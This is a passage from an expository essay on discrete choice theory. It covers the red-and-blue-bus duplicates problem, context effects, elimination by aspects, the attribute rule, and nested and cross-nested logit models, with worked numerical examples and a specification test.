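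Time pressure also matters, though the findings are not fully consistent. Spektor and colleagues report that the similarity effect appears even when people have only a quarter of a second to respond, and that it grows as the deadline lengthens. The attraction and compromise effects need more time, and a limit of 1.5 seconds nearly eliminated attraction in one difficult task. But when people can answer whenever they like, the similarity effect appears in their fast decisions and reverses in their slow ones. The two kinds of experiment need not agree, because people who take longer by choice may differ from people made to wait by an experimenter, or may be facing harder choices.

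Attraction also depends on how people learn about the attributes, and is strongest when they read numbers. In one study that Spektor and colleagues cite, the effect vanished when the researchers replaced picture-quality ratings for televisions, such as 5.5 out of 10, with actual pictures of varying haziness. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (Brendl and colleagues, 2023) suggests that pictures alone don't prevent the effect. It reports robust attraction in samples of 4,602 adults and 237 people of college age when the visual attributes differed in amount. When the attributes differed in kind, 6,005 adults showed the reverse effect, in which the inferior option made the option similar to it less popular.

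Spektor and colleagues also discuss experiments in which people learn about lotteries by watching the outcomes instead of reading descriptions. In these experiments, the compromise effect reverses, and the attraction effect weakens, disappears or reverses. Only the similarity effect stays the same as when people read descriptions. This is some reason to expect the similarity effect among commuters, who know their buses from riding them.

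Most of these experiments use menus that researchers designed to produce an effect, and Cai and Pleskac complain that nearly all of them arrange the options in the same way. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues, 2025) compared designed menus with random ones in surveys that asked people which of several foods, from a set of 100, was most like a target food. In both surveys, the odds of choosing one food over another changed with the other options on the menu, and by nearly as much with random menus as with designed ones. The researchers also checked whether the respondents were a mixture of groups with different opinions, which could have produced the same pattern, and found that they were not. Participants judged similarity rather than preference, so the result applies to preferences only by analogy.

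### When extra copies do attract choices

People sometimes behave roughly as the Luce model predicts, and give more to a kind of option because the menu lists it more often. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) examines how people divide money among beneficiaries, spread experiences over future periods or select several items from a menu. People tend to diversify over whatever categories they see. In one study, business students chose snacks from a menu headed either "cookies", "crackers" and "fruits and vegetables" or "cookies and crackers", "fruits" and "vegetables". The snacks were the same, but the headings influenced which ones the students selected.

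Suppose an employer gives staff a form for dividing a travel budget among the car, the blue bus and the red bus. Someone who splits the budget evenly over the listed options gives two thirds to buses, as the Luce formula predicts with equal weights. If the form lists only "car" and "bus", the same person gives buses half. The formula predicts this person's split correctly as long as the analyst uses the same list of options as the form.

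Fox and colleagues found this tendency weaker in people with experience of telling the options apart, and in people with stronger or more accessible preferences. In one of their tests, people picked several candies, and their choices depended on how the varieties were divided among bowls. Zax, Bass and colleagues ran three experiments of this type with 300 participants and found no clear sign of this effect, though they do not dispute the phenomenon in general. A commuter who takes one vehicle each morning also has less reason to diversify than someone picking several candies at once.

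Grouping can also make options less appealing. According to *Comparison, Grouping, and Preference*, people compare options within a group more than across groups. When each option has real advantages and disadvantages, these comparisons make all of them look worse. A transport website that lists two different bus services under one heading and the car separately might therefore make both services less appealing.

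*Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search* (Nguyen, 2026) analysed more than 800,000 searches at one online retailer. The study measured how closely each product's photograph resembled the most similar other photograph on the results page. It then compared the same product across searches, because shoppers might click on an unusual-looking product for reasons unrelated to its neighbours. Shoppers were more likely to click on a product when the page contained no close look-alike. If constant odds held, a product's resemblance to its neighbours would make no difference.

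The advantage was about 5% of the probability that a random click would land on the product. On a page of 20 products, that probability is 5%, so the advantage is about a quarter of a percentage point. If shoppers treated two products as a single option and split their clicks evenly between them, removing one would double the other's clicks. The measured effect is much smaller. But products with similar photographs can still differ in price, size or brand, so shoppers probably saw many of these look-alikes as different options.

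The advantage roughly doubled when the products' written descriptions were also very similar, as one would expect if shoppers use pictures to tell products apart when words do not help. The advantage also seems to come more from attention than from preference, because the extra clicks that a distinctive product received led to purchases and other later steps 5 to 7% less often than its other clicks.

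Near-identical products did not share clicks equally. The one higher on the page won about two thirds of the comparisons between them, while the one that better matched the search won just over half. The usual account of the bus example assumes that passengers notice both buses, are indifferent between them and so divide evenly. A shopper scanning a page, however, may click the first of two look-alikes without noticing the second. The pair then still acts as one option, but the order on the page determines which product gets the click.

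### How far people merge near-copies

The red and blue buses differ only in colour, so neither can serve as a decoy for the other. The commuter picks one of them, has no reason to spread trips over the list, and doesn't need a table of attributes to compare them. For exact copies under these conditions, the common-sense shares are probably close to the actual ones, although the experiments above mostly used options that were similar rather than identical.

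The prediction is less secure if the example changes slightly. If the red bus is slightly slower than the blue one and no cheaper, the blue bus may gain passengers from the car. If a survey asks people how they would divide twenty trips among the listed services, they may give buses extra trips because there are two of them. Bobu and colleagues ran a user study with robot paths, where neighbouring options differ too little for a shop or bus company to offer them separately.

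An analyst can therefore be fairly confident that the assumption of constant odds will fail when some options resemble each other, but less confident about the size of the error. When two of three options are alike and about equally good, a sensible default is to move the forecast for the third from the Luce model's 1/3 towards 1/2. If one of the similar options is plainly worse than the other, this adjustment can make the forecast less accurate.

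## How do elimination by aspects and the attribute rule explain the similarity effect?

If a single score per option is too little information to handle duplicates, a model can instead describe what each option is like. In *Elimination by aspects*, Tversky (1972) treated every option as a collection of features, which he called aspects. An aspect can be a quality that an option either has or lacks, such as being blue, or a threshold, such as costing less than some maximum price (Kohli and Jedidi, 2017, *Relation Between EBA and Nested Logit Models*). Each aspect has a positive weight that reflects how much the chooser cares about it.

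1. Consider the aspects that some options on the menu have and others lack. Pick one of these aspects, with probability proportional to its weight.
2. Drop every option that lacks it.
3. Repeat with the options that remain, until there is only one. If the remaining options have exactly the same aspects, pick one at random.

Written as a formula, the probability of choosing option *a* from menu *M* is

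P(*a* from *M*) = Σ *w*(*k*) P(*a* from *M*ₖ) / Σ *w*(*j*).

Here *w*(*k*) is the weight of aspect *k*, and *M*ₖ is the set of options on the menu that have *k*. The sum in the numerator runs over the aspects that *a* has and at least one other option lacks. The sum in the denominator runs over the aspects that some but not all options on the menu have. The formula is recursive because it computes the probability on a large menu from the probabilities on smaller ones.

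With only two options, the first aspect picked settles the matter. Let *W*(*a* − *b*) be the total weight of the aspects that *a* has and *b* lacks. Then

P(*a* over *b*) = *W*(*a* − *b*) / (*W*(*a* − *b*) + *W*(*b* − *a*)).

Anything the two options share has no effect on the choice between them, however much the chooser cares about it. For example, two flats in the same street are equally close to the station, so that distance plays no part in choosing between them.

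### Why both buses must go at once

The two-option formula is older than Tversky's theory. *Heuristic Choice Models*, a set of lecture slides, traces it to the psychologist Frank Restle, whose model handles larger menus by a tournament in which the winner of one pair faces another option. Suppose the first pair is drawn at random from the car and the two buses, and every meeting between the car and a bus is a fresh even contest. The buses meet first one time in three, and the car then needs to win once, with probability 1/2. Otherwise the car has to beat both buses in turn, with probability 1/4. Its overall chance is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/3, the same as in the Luce model.

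The tournament fails because the car has to beat the second bus separately after beating the first. In elimination by aspects, an aspect that rules out one bus also rules out the other. Rieskamp and colleagues suppose that the car is convenient and the buses are environmentally friendly. If the two aspects have equal weight, half the time the traveller thinks of convenience first, drops both buses and drives. The other half of the time the traveller thinks of the environment first, drops the car and picks a bus at random. The car is therefore chosen with probability 1/2 and each bus with probability 1/4, which matches common sense.

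The theory also covers buses that are similar but not identical. Suppose the car and each bus have aspects with a total weight of 1. For each bus, a part *s* of that weight comes from aspects the buses share, and the rest comes from aspects unique to that bus. In a choice between any two options, each still has a probability of 1/2. When all three are available, the weights add up to 1 + *s* + 2(1 − *s*) = 3 − *s*, so the car's probability is 1/(3 − *s*).

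| Part of each bus's weight that is shared | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.9 | 48% | 26% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |

If the bus company gradually repaints the red bus to match the blue one, the car's share now rises smoothly to one half instead of jumping there.

The first row is the Luce model. When no aspect belongs to two options, picking any aspect leaves just one option, so each option's probability is proportional to the total weight of its aspects. Aspects that every option has make no difference, since they eliminate nothing. The Luce model is therefore reasonable when each aspect belongs either to one option or to all of them.

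### Paris, Rome and a small bonus

A holiday version of Leonard Savage's example of the pony and bicycles shows the problem with giving each option a single score, using only choices between pairs. A traveller is equally likely to choose a trip to Paris or a trip to Rome. A third offer is the same trip to Paris with a free cup of coffee. The traveller will presumably always choose Paris with the coffee over Paris without it. But the coffee will hardly affect the choice between Paris and Rome, so the choice between Paris with coffee and Rome should remain close to even.

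No model that gives each option a single score can produce this. People choose Paris and Rome equally often, so the two must have the same score. People always choose the coffee trip over plain Paris, so the model must predict that they always choose it over Rome too.

In elimination by aspects, suppose Paris and Rome each have separate aspects with a total weight of 100, and the coffee has a weight of 1. When the choice is between Paris with coffee and plain Paris, the shared Paris aspects cancel, so the trip with coffee wins with probability 1. Against Rome, it wins with probability 101/201, or 50.2%. A small advantage matters more when the options differ in little else. If all three trips are available, Rome is chosen 49.8% of the time and plain Paris is never chosen.

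Models with a single score imply a property called strong stochastic transitivity. If people choose *a* over *b* at least half the time, and *b* over *c* at least half the time, they must choose *a* over *c* at least as often as the larger of those two percentages. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) attributes this requirement to models that ignore how differentiated the options are. The coffee trip beats Paris 100% of the time and Paris ties with Rome, so the property requires the coffee trip to beat Rome 100% of the time. The traveller violates it by sometimes choosing Rome.

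Real choices often violate the rule. In one study that Rieskamp and colleagues review, people said which of two celebrities they would rather talk to for an hour, and 46% of the possible triples broke the rule. In a study of gambles, 25% did. Some of these violations must be noise, since one estimated percentage can fall on the wrong side of another by chance, but the violations also tend to follow a pattern. Barbara Mellers and colleagues compared three gambles with almost the same average winnings.

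| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 29% | $3.00 |
| B | 5% | $17.50 |
| C | 9% | $9.70 |

People preferred A to B 59% of the time and B to C 72% of the time. The researchers asked how strongly people preferred each gamble, and the reviewers converted the answers into percentages. Strong transitivity requires people to prefer A to C at least 72% of the time, but they did so only 51% of the time. B and C have similar chances of winning, so the difference in their prizes may have stood out and made B look much better than C.

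Elimination by aspects explains part of this result. It requires only that A beat C at least as often as the smaller of the two percentages, which is 59% here, but the observed figure is 51%. The theory allows similarity to make the choice between B and C more decisive, but it does not allow A to do worse against C than against B when C is less popular than B.

### One draw of luck per aspect

The Luce model treats each copy of an option as if it had its own random draw, whereas elimination by aspects assigns the draws to aspects. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) derive Tversky's model by giving every aspect a random utility, drawn independently from an extreme value distribution, the family that includes the Gumbel. The alarm clocks that produced the Luce formula work here too, with one clock for each aspect, and the chooser considers the aspects in the order their clocks ring. Two identical buses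 share all their clocks, so adding the second bus creates no extra chance of an early ring.

This derivation also shows why elimination by aspects satisfies regularity, the rule that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. Once the clocks have ordered the aspects, two options are ranked by the first aspect that only one of them has, and the option with that aspect ranks higher. This gives a complete ranking of the options, like the order of words in a dictionary, and the chooser takes the highest-ranked option on the menu. Because the ranking does not depend on which options are available, elimination by aspects is a random utility model and cannot produce the attraction effect.

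For the laptops, it predicts that the decoy will have no effect. Laptop A has the larger screen, B is lighter, and decoy D matches B's screen but weighs slightly more. B meets every weight limit that D meets. If the buyer first thinks of screen size, A wins as before. If the buyer first thinks of lightness, they eliminate A, and B then beats D. A and B therefore keep the shares they had without D, whereas in experiments B's share tends to rise.

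Rieskamp and colleagues prove that the theory does not produce the compromise effect either. Tversky and Itamar Simonson later proposed another theory to explain that effect. In this theory, people compare each option's advantages and disadvantages with those of its rivals, but it cannot produce the similarity effect.

The elimination process is also odd because a traveller who first considers cost, and sets a limit of €100, rejects a €101 flight however good it is otherwise. People may well screen a long list of flights this way, but the process is a less convincing description of how they choose between the last two. Kohli and Jedidi (2017) extend the model so that the chooser first screens options by aspects and then weighs the merits of the remaining options against each other.

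### Preference trees

The weights are hard to estimate because there can be so many of them. Aspects that belong to exactly the same options can be merged into one, so the model needs one weight for every group of options that might share an aspect. Ten options form 1,022 such groups, excluding the empty group and the full one. Only the ratios between the weights affect the choice probabilities, so there are 1,021 numbers to estimate.

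In 1979 Tversky and Shmuel Sattath proposed a simpler version, the preference tree, in which the groups can sit inside one another but cannot partly overlap. Kohli and Jedidi give the example of a traveller choosing between ground and air. The ground branch divides into train, bus and car, and the air branch into first, business and economy class. Each link stands for the aspects that all the options below it share. A tree with ten options has at most 18 links, and so at most 17 free weights.

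Tversky and Sattath proved that, on a tree, elimination by aspects gives the same probabilities as a simpler procedure. The chooser starts at the top and picks a branch with probability proportional to its total weight, including the links further down, then repeats this within the chosen branch until one option is left. In the example of the partly similar buses, the bus branch has a weight of *s* for the shared aspects plus 1 − *s* for each bus, for a total of 2 − *s*. The car has a weight of 1, so its probability is 1/(3 − *s*), the same as before.

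This result means that a traveller who first chooses between bus and car, and then between buses, behaves exactly like one who considers aspects in no fixed order, so we cannot tell from choice data alone which process a traveller used. Kohli and Jedidi prove that the tree's probabilities also match those of the nested logit model, which economists developed separately.

Trees cannot represent similarities that cut across each other. With an electric car, a petrol car, an electric bus and a diesel bus, the analyst has to put either vehicle type or power source at the top of the tree. To describe a traveller who cares about both, the analyst needs the more general model.

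### The attribute rule

Gul and colleagues keep the idea of shared features but replace repeated elimination with just two steps. The chooser picks an attribute by the Luce formula and then uses a second Luce formula to pick an option that has it. Besides a weight *w*(*k*) for each attribute, the model has an intensity η(*k*, *a*), a whole number that measures how strongly option *a* has attribute *k*. An intensity of 0 means that the option lacks it. The probability of choosing *a* is

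P(*a* from *M*) = Σ [*w*(*k*) / *W*(*M*)] × [η(*k*, *a*) / η(*k*, *M*)],

where the sum runs over the attributes of *a*, *W*(*M*) is the total weight of all attributes found on the menu, and η(*k*, *M*) is the total intensity of attribute *k* over the options on the menu. An attribute counts once in *W*(*M*), however many options have it. This is why copies of a bus do not take choices from a train.

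In their example of the train and three coloured buses, the Luce formula needed different weights for different menus. A single bus is chosen over the train with probability 0.6, but when all three buses are available, each is chosen with probability 0.2 and the train with probability 0.4. The attribute rule fits both menus if the bus attribute has weight 3 and the train attribute has weight 2. The chooser picks the bus attribute with probability 3/5 on either menu, and when there are three buses, they split that probability equally.

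The second example concerns three airlines and two destinations. Airline *r* flies to both destinations, *s* only to the first and *t* only to the second. The traveller has no preference between the destinations or among the airlines. When only *r* and *s* are available, the traveller wants the first destination half the time and then chooses evenly between the airlines. The other half of the time, the traveller wants the second destination and must choose *r*. So *r* is chosen with probability 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, and by the same reasoning the probability is 3/4 against *t*. When all three are available, *r* has one competitor on each route and is chosen with probability 1/2. In the Luce model, *r* would need three times the weight of each of the others to match the pairwise probabilities, and would then be chosen with probability 3/5 when all three are available.

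Together, *s* and *t* duplicate *r* because between them they fly to the same places as *r*, though neither airline is a duplicate on its own. A tree cannot represent this because *r* would have to be on two branches. Elimination by aspects allows the overlap, but Gul and colleagues note that it still cannot come close to these probabilities. If its weights give *r* a probability of 3/4 in both pairs, it must give *r* a probability of at least 9/16 on the full menu.

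The two theories differ in the value they give an extra feature. If the aspects in Tversky's model are simply the destinations, *r* has everything *s* has plus one more aspect, so the traveller always chooses *r* over *s*. That prediction is right when the extra feature is free coffee, which the traveller can enjoy in Paris, but wrong when it is a second destination, which is of no use to someone who has decided to fly to the first.

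The attribute rule has the opposite difficulty with the free coffee. If both trips to Paris have the Paris attribute with an intensity of 1, a traveller who picks that attribute is equally likely to choose either trip, so the coffee barely raises the chance of choosing the trip that includes it. Raising the Paris intensity of the trip with coffee to 999 makes the traveller nearly always choose it over the plain trip, while the choice between Paris and Rome remains about even. But the intensity then represents which of two similar trips the traveller tends to choose, rather than how much Paris each trip contains.

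Intensities can produce circular preferences. Gul and colleagues construct an example with three options, where people choose *r* over *s*, *s* over *t* and *t* over *r*, each with probability 3/5. Each pair shares one attribute, and the option with more of it is chosen more often. Elimination by aspects does not allow such a circle.

### What the theorems prove

The main theorem derives the attribute rule from two requirements. The first is that adding a duplicate of an option already on the menu doesn't change the probabilities of unrelated options. Two options are duplicates here if swapping one for the other never affects how often people choose the rest. The second requirement is a weaker form of independence. If people choose *a* over one competitor more often than they choose *b* over it, the same must hold for any other competitor, as long as neither competitor shares attributes with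 *a* or *b*. When the available options are varied enough, the choice models that satisfy both requirements are exactly the attribute rules.

Blavatskyy (2023) also starts from Luce's axiom and weakens it to obtain a model that gives the expected shares for the car and the two buses.

Under the same conditions, Gul and colleagues prove that choices reveal the attributes. The modeller doesn't have to decide in advance that buses form a group, because the choice probabilities determine which options share attributes, what each attribute is worth and, up to a change of scale, how intensely each option has it. But "varied enough" requires, among other things, that each attribute have several options with that attribute and no other. Few real menus meet this requirement, and on a sparser menu, different sets of attributes can explain the same choices equally well.

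A third theorem shows that every attribute rule is a random utility model, and that an attribute rule can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes. A population of commuters with fixed rankings illustrates the second part. Each ranking is an attribute, weighted by the share of commuters who hold it. Within each attribute, the lowest-ranked option has an intensity of 1, the next 1,000 and the next 1,000,000. Picking an attribute then amounts to picking a commuter, who almost always takes the best option available.

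The attribute rule by itself predicts little, because an analyst who is free to invent attributes can use it to fit nearly everything that a random utility model can fit. It makes sharp predictions about a new bus only once the attributes have been fixed, either from a very rich set of earlier choices or by judgement.

Gul and colleagues also apply the rule to decisions made in stages, where duplicates arise even if the final options are all distinct. For example, if a diner can order soup now, or keep the menu and order soup or salad later, soup appears twice. In their version, a postponed choice has the attributes of all the options it could lead to, with their intensities added, so postponing a choice does not affect the probability of anything outside it. If the diner has three successive chances to order either dish, and likes both dishes equally, each has a probability of 1/2. Surprisingly,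 removing the last chance to order soup raises its overall probability to 13/24, because the diner puts off ordering it less often.

### Models that accumulate preference over time

Since the attribute rule satisfies regularity, it cannot produce the attraction effect as it stands. Gul and colleagues suggest, but do not develop, the idea of allowing attributes with negative weights. If a high price counts against an option, a decoy with the same high price would share the penalty and make the original option look better.

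Decision field theory gets the similarity, attraction and compromise effects from one process. At each moment *t*, the preference *Q* for option *a* is

*Q*ₜ(*a*) = *m* *Q*ₜ₋₁(*a*) + *U*ₜ(*a*) − Σ *c*(*a*, *b*) *Q*ₜ₋₁(*b*),

where the sum runs over the rivals *b*. The constant *m* controls how much of the earlier preference persists, *U*ₜ(*a*) is how good *a* looks on the attribute that has the person's attention at that moment, and *c*(*a*, *b*) is larger for more similar options. The person chooses the first option whose preference crosses a threshold.

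The similarity effect comes from *U*, much as in elimination by aspects. When attention falls on the environment, both buses gain together and split the choices made at those moments, while the car gains at other times. The last term produces the attraction and compromise effects. In the attraction effect, a poor decoy's negative preference raises preference for the option near it. In the compromise effect, the middle camera competes with both extremes, which therefore tend to rise and fall together. The extremes split the occasions when they are ahead, while the middle camera is chosen on the rest.

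The leaky, competing accumulator, which Marius Usher and James McClelland applied to preferences in 2004, also explains the similarity effect by shifting attention. It differs in explaining the attraction effect by loss aversion, meaning that a disadvantage counts for more than an advantage of the same size.

These models ask more of the researcher. A Luce model of cameras that differ in price and quality needs two weights. Decision field theory also needs the persistence *m*, the threshold, the amount of noise, the chance that attention moves to each attribute and a rule that turns the distance between options into *c*. With three or more options and a threshold, there is generally no simple formula for the choice probabilities, so researchers simulate the process many times for each set of values they try. Rieskamp and colleagues nevertheless call decision field theory the more economical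 explanation, because it can account for several effects with one set of values where a flexible random utility model needs different ones. (Busemeyer, who helped to create the theory, is one of the three authors.)

Psychologists have not settled on one such model either. *Establishing the laws of preferential choice behavior* classifies more than 150 models of choice by which of eight mathematical properties they combine, and reports that the field has no consensus on which properties are essential.

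Whether a more complex model is worthwhile depends on the menu. Rieskamp and colleagues expect regularity to hold when no option is obviously inferior, even if some options are more similar than others. Two good bus services and a car fit that description, so a planner can use a random utility model with shared aspects. A shop that lists a decoy beside the laptop it wants to sell needs a model in which the decoy can make customers more likely to choose that laptop.

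## How do nested logit and its generalizations group similar options?

The nested logit model predicts the same choices as a preference tree, but economists arrived at it through random utility. In the Luce model, each option's utility has an independent random part. In nested logit, the analyst groups similar options into nests, and the random part is partly shared within a nest. The dissimilarity parameter λ measures how distinct the members of a nest are. At λ = 1 their random parts are independent, as in the Luce model, and near 0 they are almost identical.

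### First a nest, then an option

The model applies the Luce formula twice. The steps below use β = 1, and *R*(*a*) is the reward of option *a*, as before.

1. For each nest *N*, compute the inclusive value *I*(*N*) = ln Σ exp(*R*(*b*)/λ), where the sum runs over the options *b* in the nest. The person picks a nest with probability proportional to exp(λ*I*(*N*)).
2. Within that nest, the person picks option *a* with probability proportional to exp(*R*(*a*)/λ).

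A nest's score is its inclusive value multiplied by λ. Apart from a constant, this equals the average value that a person gets from the best option in the nest, including the random part of that value. A nest with several good options therefore scores higher than a nest with one, by an amount that depends on λ. For *n* identical options with reward *u*, the score is *u* + λ ln *n*, which is a smaller bonus for duplicates than the full ln *n* that the Luce model gives.

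Suppose the car and both buses have a reward of 0, so each has a weight of 1. The car is alone in its nest, so its weight stays 1, while the two buses together have a weight of 2^λ. The car's probability is therefore 1/(1 + 2^λ).

| λ for the bus nest | Car | Each bus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.293 |
| 0.2 | 0.465 | 0.267 |
| Close to 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If only the blue bus runs, λ cancels out and the probability of choosing the car is 1/2. The same rewards therefore fit both menus, which is impossible in the Luce model.

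Dividing rewards by λ also makes choices within a nest more decisive. If the blue bus is better than the red one by 0.5, the odds of choosing it over the red bus are 1.6 to 1 when λ is 1, but 12 to 1 when λ is 0.2. When λ is near 0, almost everyone who takes a bus takes the better one, however small its advantage. This matches the example in which a trip to Paris with free coffee always beats plain Paris and roughly ties with Rome.

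The model also changes the forecast of who switches when a bus improves. If the red bus's reward rises slightly, every option outside the nest loses the same percentage of its travellers, as in the Luce model, but the blue bus loses a larger percentage. In a town where half the travellers drive and a quarter use each bus, one third of the red bus's new passengers come from the blue bus under the Luce model. Under nested logit, 60% do when λ = 0.5 and 82% when λ = 0.2.

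Lerman's study of housing in Washington, D.C., estimated a multiplier on the logarithm of a tract's size. McFadden proves that this multiplier is the λ of a nested logit if the homes in a tract look alike on the recorded features. The estimate was 0.492, with a standard error of 0.094, which puts it about five standard errors from both 0 and 1. Doubling the number of homes in a tract then multiplies the tract's weight by 1.41, whereas the Luce model would double it. For a tract that attracts 10% of buyers, the forecast share after doubling is 13.5%, compared with 18.2% under the Luce model.

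### The generalized-extreme-value family

Several transport researchers developed versions of nested logit in the 1970s. McFadden credits Scott Cardell with apparently the first such formula, for one option alone and two in a nest, as in the bus example. In 1978 McFadden showed that nested logit belongs to a large class of random utility models, the generalized-extreme-value family, whose probabilities can all be derived in the same way.

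The construction starts with a generating function *G*, which takes the Luce weights *v*(*a*) = exp(*R*(*a*)) of all the options on the menu and returns one number. *G* must meet four conditions.

- *G* is never negative.
- Multiplying every weight by a constant multiplies *G* by the same constant.
- *G* grows without limit if any one weight does.
- The derivative of *G* with respect to any one weight is never negative. Differentiating again with respect to a second option's weight gives a result that is never positive, a third gives one that is never negative, and the signs go on alternating.

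The probability of choosing *a* is then

P(*a*) = *v*(*a*) *G*ₐ / *G*,

where *G*ₐ is the derivative of *G* with respect to *v*(*a*). The second condition makes these probabilities add up to 1. The others ensure that a genuine random utility model lies behind them, in which the probability that every random part ε(*j*) is at most *x*(*j*) is exp(−*G*(exp(−*x*(1)), exp(−*x*(2)), …)).

If *G* is the plain sum of the weights, every derivative is 1 and the Luce formula results. For nested logit, *G* is the sum of the nests' combined weights. With the car and two buses that is

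*G* = *v*(car) + (*v*(blue)^(1/λ) + *v*(red)^(1/λ))^λ.

When all three weights are 1, *G* is 1 + 2^λ and its derivative with respect to the car's weight is 1, which gives the car's probability in the table. The fourth condition explains the limits on λ. The derivative of *G* with respect to the blue bus's weight and then the red bus's has the same sign as λ − 1, so λ must not exceed 1.

The generating function also measures how well off travellers are, because the average value of the best option on the menu is ln *G* plus a constant of about 0.577. In the earlier example, where β is 0.1 per minute saved, adding an identical red bus is worth ln(3/2)/0.1, or about 4 minutes, to every traveller under the Luce model. With λ near 0 it is worth almost nothing, as it should be for a bus that differs only in colour. A city using the Luce model in a cost-benefit analysis can therefore overestimate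 the benefits of a new service, even if it doesn't use the predicted shares.

*Choice Probability Generating Functions* (Fosgerau, McFadden and Bierlaire, 2013) extends the idea to every model that adds a random part to each option's reward. McFadden's original family is attractive because its members have explicit formulas, so an analyst can compute probabilities without simulation.

### Options that resemble several others

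A plain nested logit puts each option in one nest, so it has the same trouble as a preference tree with the electric car, petrol car, electric bus and diesel bus. The cross-nested logit model divides each option among several nests. Koppelman and Sethi, in *Closed Form Discrete Choice Models*, describe it as giving each option *a* a share α(*a*, *N*) in each nest *N*, with the shares adding up to 1. The generating function is

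*G* = Σ (Σ (α(*b*, *N*) *v*(*b*))^(1/λ))^λ,

where the outer sum runs over nests and the inner sum over the options in each.

Suppose the four vehicles are equally good, and each belongs half to a nest for its type and half to a nest for its power source. By symmetry, each gets 25% of passengers. If the diesel bus stops running and λ is close to 0, the petrol car and the electric bus rise to 37.5% each, because each shared a nest with the diesel bus. The electric car shared no nest with it and stays at 25%. In a plain nested logit with vehicle type at the top, all the diesel bus's passengers would switch to the electric bus.

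The cross-nested model can also approximate arbitrarily closely the choice probabilities in the airline example of Gul and colleagues, in which *r* flies to two destinations and *s* and *t* each fly to a different one of them. The model has a nest for each destination, with half of *r* in each, and gives *r* twice the weight of *s* or *t*. As λ approaches 0, the probability of choosing *r* approaches 3/4 when only one of *s* and *t* is available and 1/2 when both are.

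The paired combinatorial logit model, presented in *A Paired Combinatorial Logit Model for Travel Demand Analysis* (Chu, 1989), makes a nest out of every possible pair of options and gives each pair its own λ. The analyst does not have to decide which options belong together, because the estimated λ for each pair shows how similar the two options are. With *J* options, each option belongs to *J* − 1 pairs and is allocated equally among them.

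Koppelman and Sethi point out that the equal shares cap the correlation between any two options at 1/(*J* − 1), however alike the two may be. In the bus example the cap is 1/2. Even with λ near 0 for the pair of buses and 1 for the other two pairs, the car's share reaches only 40%, so the model cannot handle the example that motivates it. *The Generalized Nested Logit Model* (Wen and Koppelman, 2000) removes the restriction by letting both the shares and the λs vary from nest to nest. However, the analyst again has to choose the nests, and has more numbers to estimate.

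When options have a natural order, such as departure times, each nest can hold neighbouring options. Koppelman and Sethi describe such a model, by the economist Kenneth Small, in which a train at 8:15 competes more with the 8:00 than with the 10:00.

### Who draws the nests

The analyst has to choose the nests. Koppelman and Sethi count 250 possible structures for five options. They note that trying them all is laborious, but that ruling some out in advance may mean missing something the data would have shown.

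Two nested logits can fit the same data almost equally well but make different predictions. Wen and Koppelman analyse the choices of 4,324 travellers between Toronto and Montreal, using data that the railway company VIA Rail assembled in 1989 to estimate demand for high-speed trains. About 51% drove, 34% flew, 14% took the train and 16 people took the bus. One nested logit groups the train with the car, and another groups the plane with the car. Their fit is almost equal, and both fit significantly better than the Luce model. In the first, a better train draws disproportionately on drivers. In the second, it attracts the same percentage of drivers as of flyers.

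The paired-combinatorial model, which allows the car to be similar to both rivals at once, fits significantly better than either nested logit. Part of the problem, then, was that a plain nested logit can group the car with only one rival.

Sometimes the nests look natural until one thinks about the customers. Gerrits and Akkerman (2026), in *Why Customer Choice Models Matter*, discuss shoppers who choose a time for a grocery delivery. In their example, slots at 8:00 and 17:00 form a standard nest, and a discounted slot at noon has a nest to itself. If the shop withdraws the 8:00 slot, the model moves most of its customers to 17:00. That makes sense if they dislike whatever comes with the discounted slot, but a customer who is out in the evenings would surely take noon. (The Luce model is still the workhorse of this field, and Gerrits and Akkerman complain that many authors cite constant odds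 as a limitation and then assume them anyway.)

Nested logit also keeps some odds constant, both within nests and between them. Within a nest, the odds between two options do not depend on the rest of the menu. If an analyst puts a train and the blue bus in one nest for public transport, a new red bus in that nest takes the same percentage of passengers from both, so the duplicates problem recurs within the nest. A smaller nest for the buses inside the larger one would fix this. Between nests, the odds of driving rather than taking the bus change when the bus nest gains an option, but not when a third nest does. If a new tram resembles the bus and the analyst gives it a separate nest, the model will not reflect the resemblance. Mixed logit, the subject of the next section, can represent similarity without a fixed set of nests.

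An estimate of λ outside the range from 0 to 1 is a sign that something is wrong. A negative λ would mean that people who go by bus tend to choose the worse bus. With a λ above 1, the model can predict that a new bus will attract passengers to the old one. For example, if the car has ten times the weight of each bus and λ is 2, adding the red bus raises the blue bus's share from 9% to 14%, which no random utility model allows. The analyst may have drawn the nests badly or left out an important variable. People may also really behave this way, as they do when a decoy raises the share of a similar option, and in that case redrawing the nests will not help.

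### Testing for constant odds

An analyst can test the Luce model by fitting a nested logit and checking whether λ differs from 1 by more than chance, but must first propose a nest. Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, offer a test that does not require a nest. If the odds are constant, people who chose one of a few options from a long menu should have chosen among those few as if the rest had not been there. The analyst therefore estimates the model twice, once with everybody and the full menu, and once with a reduced menu and only the people who chose something on it. If the Luce model is right, the two sets of estimates should differ only by chance.

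For a single coefficient θ, the test statistic is

*T* = (θ_reduced − θ_full)² / (variance of θ_reduced − variance of θ_full).

One variance is subtracted from the other because the full-menu estimate makes the best use of the data when the Luce model is true. A large *T* is evidence against the model. With several coefficients, covariance matrices replace the variances.

Hausman and McFadden apply the test to 1,408 American households, which in 1975 had an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer or no dryer. The model includes the purchase price and the running cost. The ratio of their coefficients implies a discount rate, which measures how heavily households discount future savings when they decide what to pay today. With all three options included, the implied rate was an implausibly high 120% or so a year. When Hausman and McFadden left out the households without a dryer, the coefficient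 on running cost nearly tripled and the implied rate fell to about 40%. The test decisively rejected the Luce model (*T* was 20.9, and if the model were correct it would exceed 16.8 only 1% of the time).

They then fitted a nested logit with the two dryers in one nest, which gave an estimated λ of 0.364 (standard error 0.123) and an implied discount rate of 72%. To show how this λ affects a forecast, we can suppose that gas dryers disappeared and, for simplicity, that all the households are alike.

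| | Electric dryer | Gas dryer | No dryer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households in the survey | 599 | 362 | 447 |
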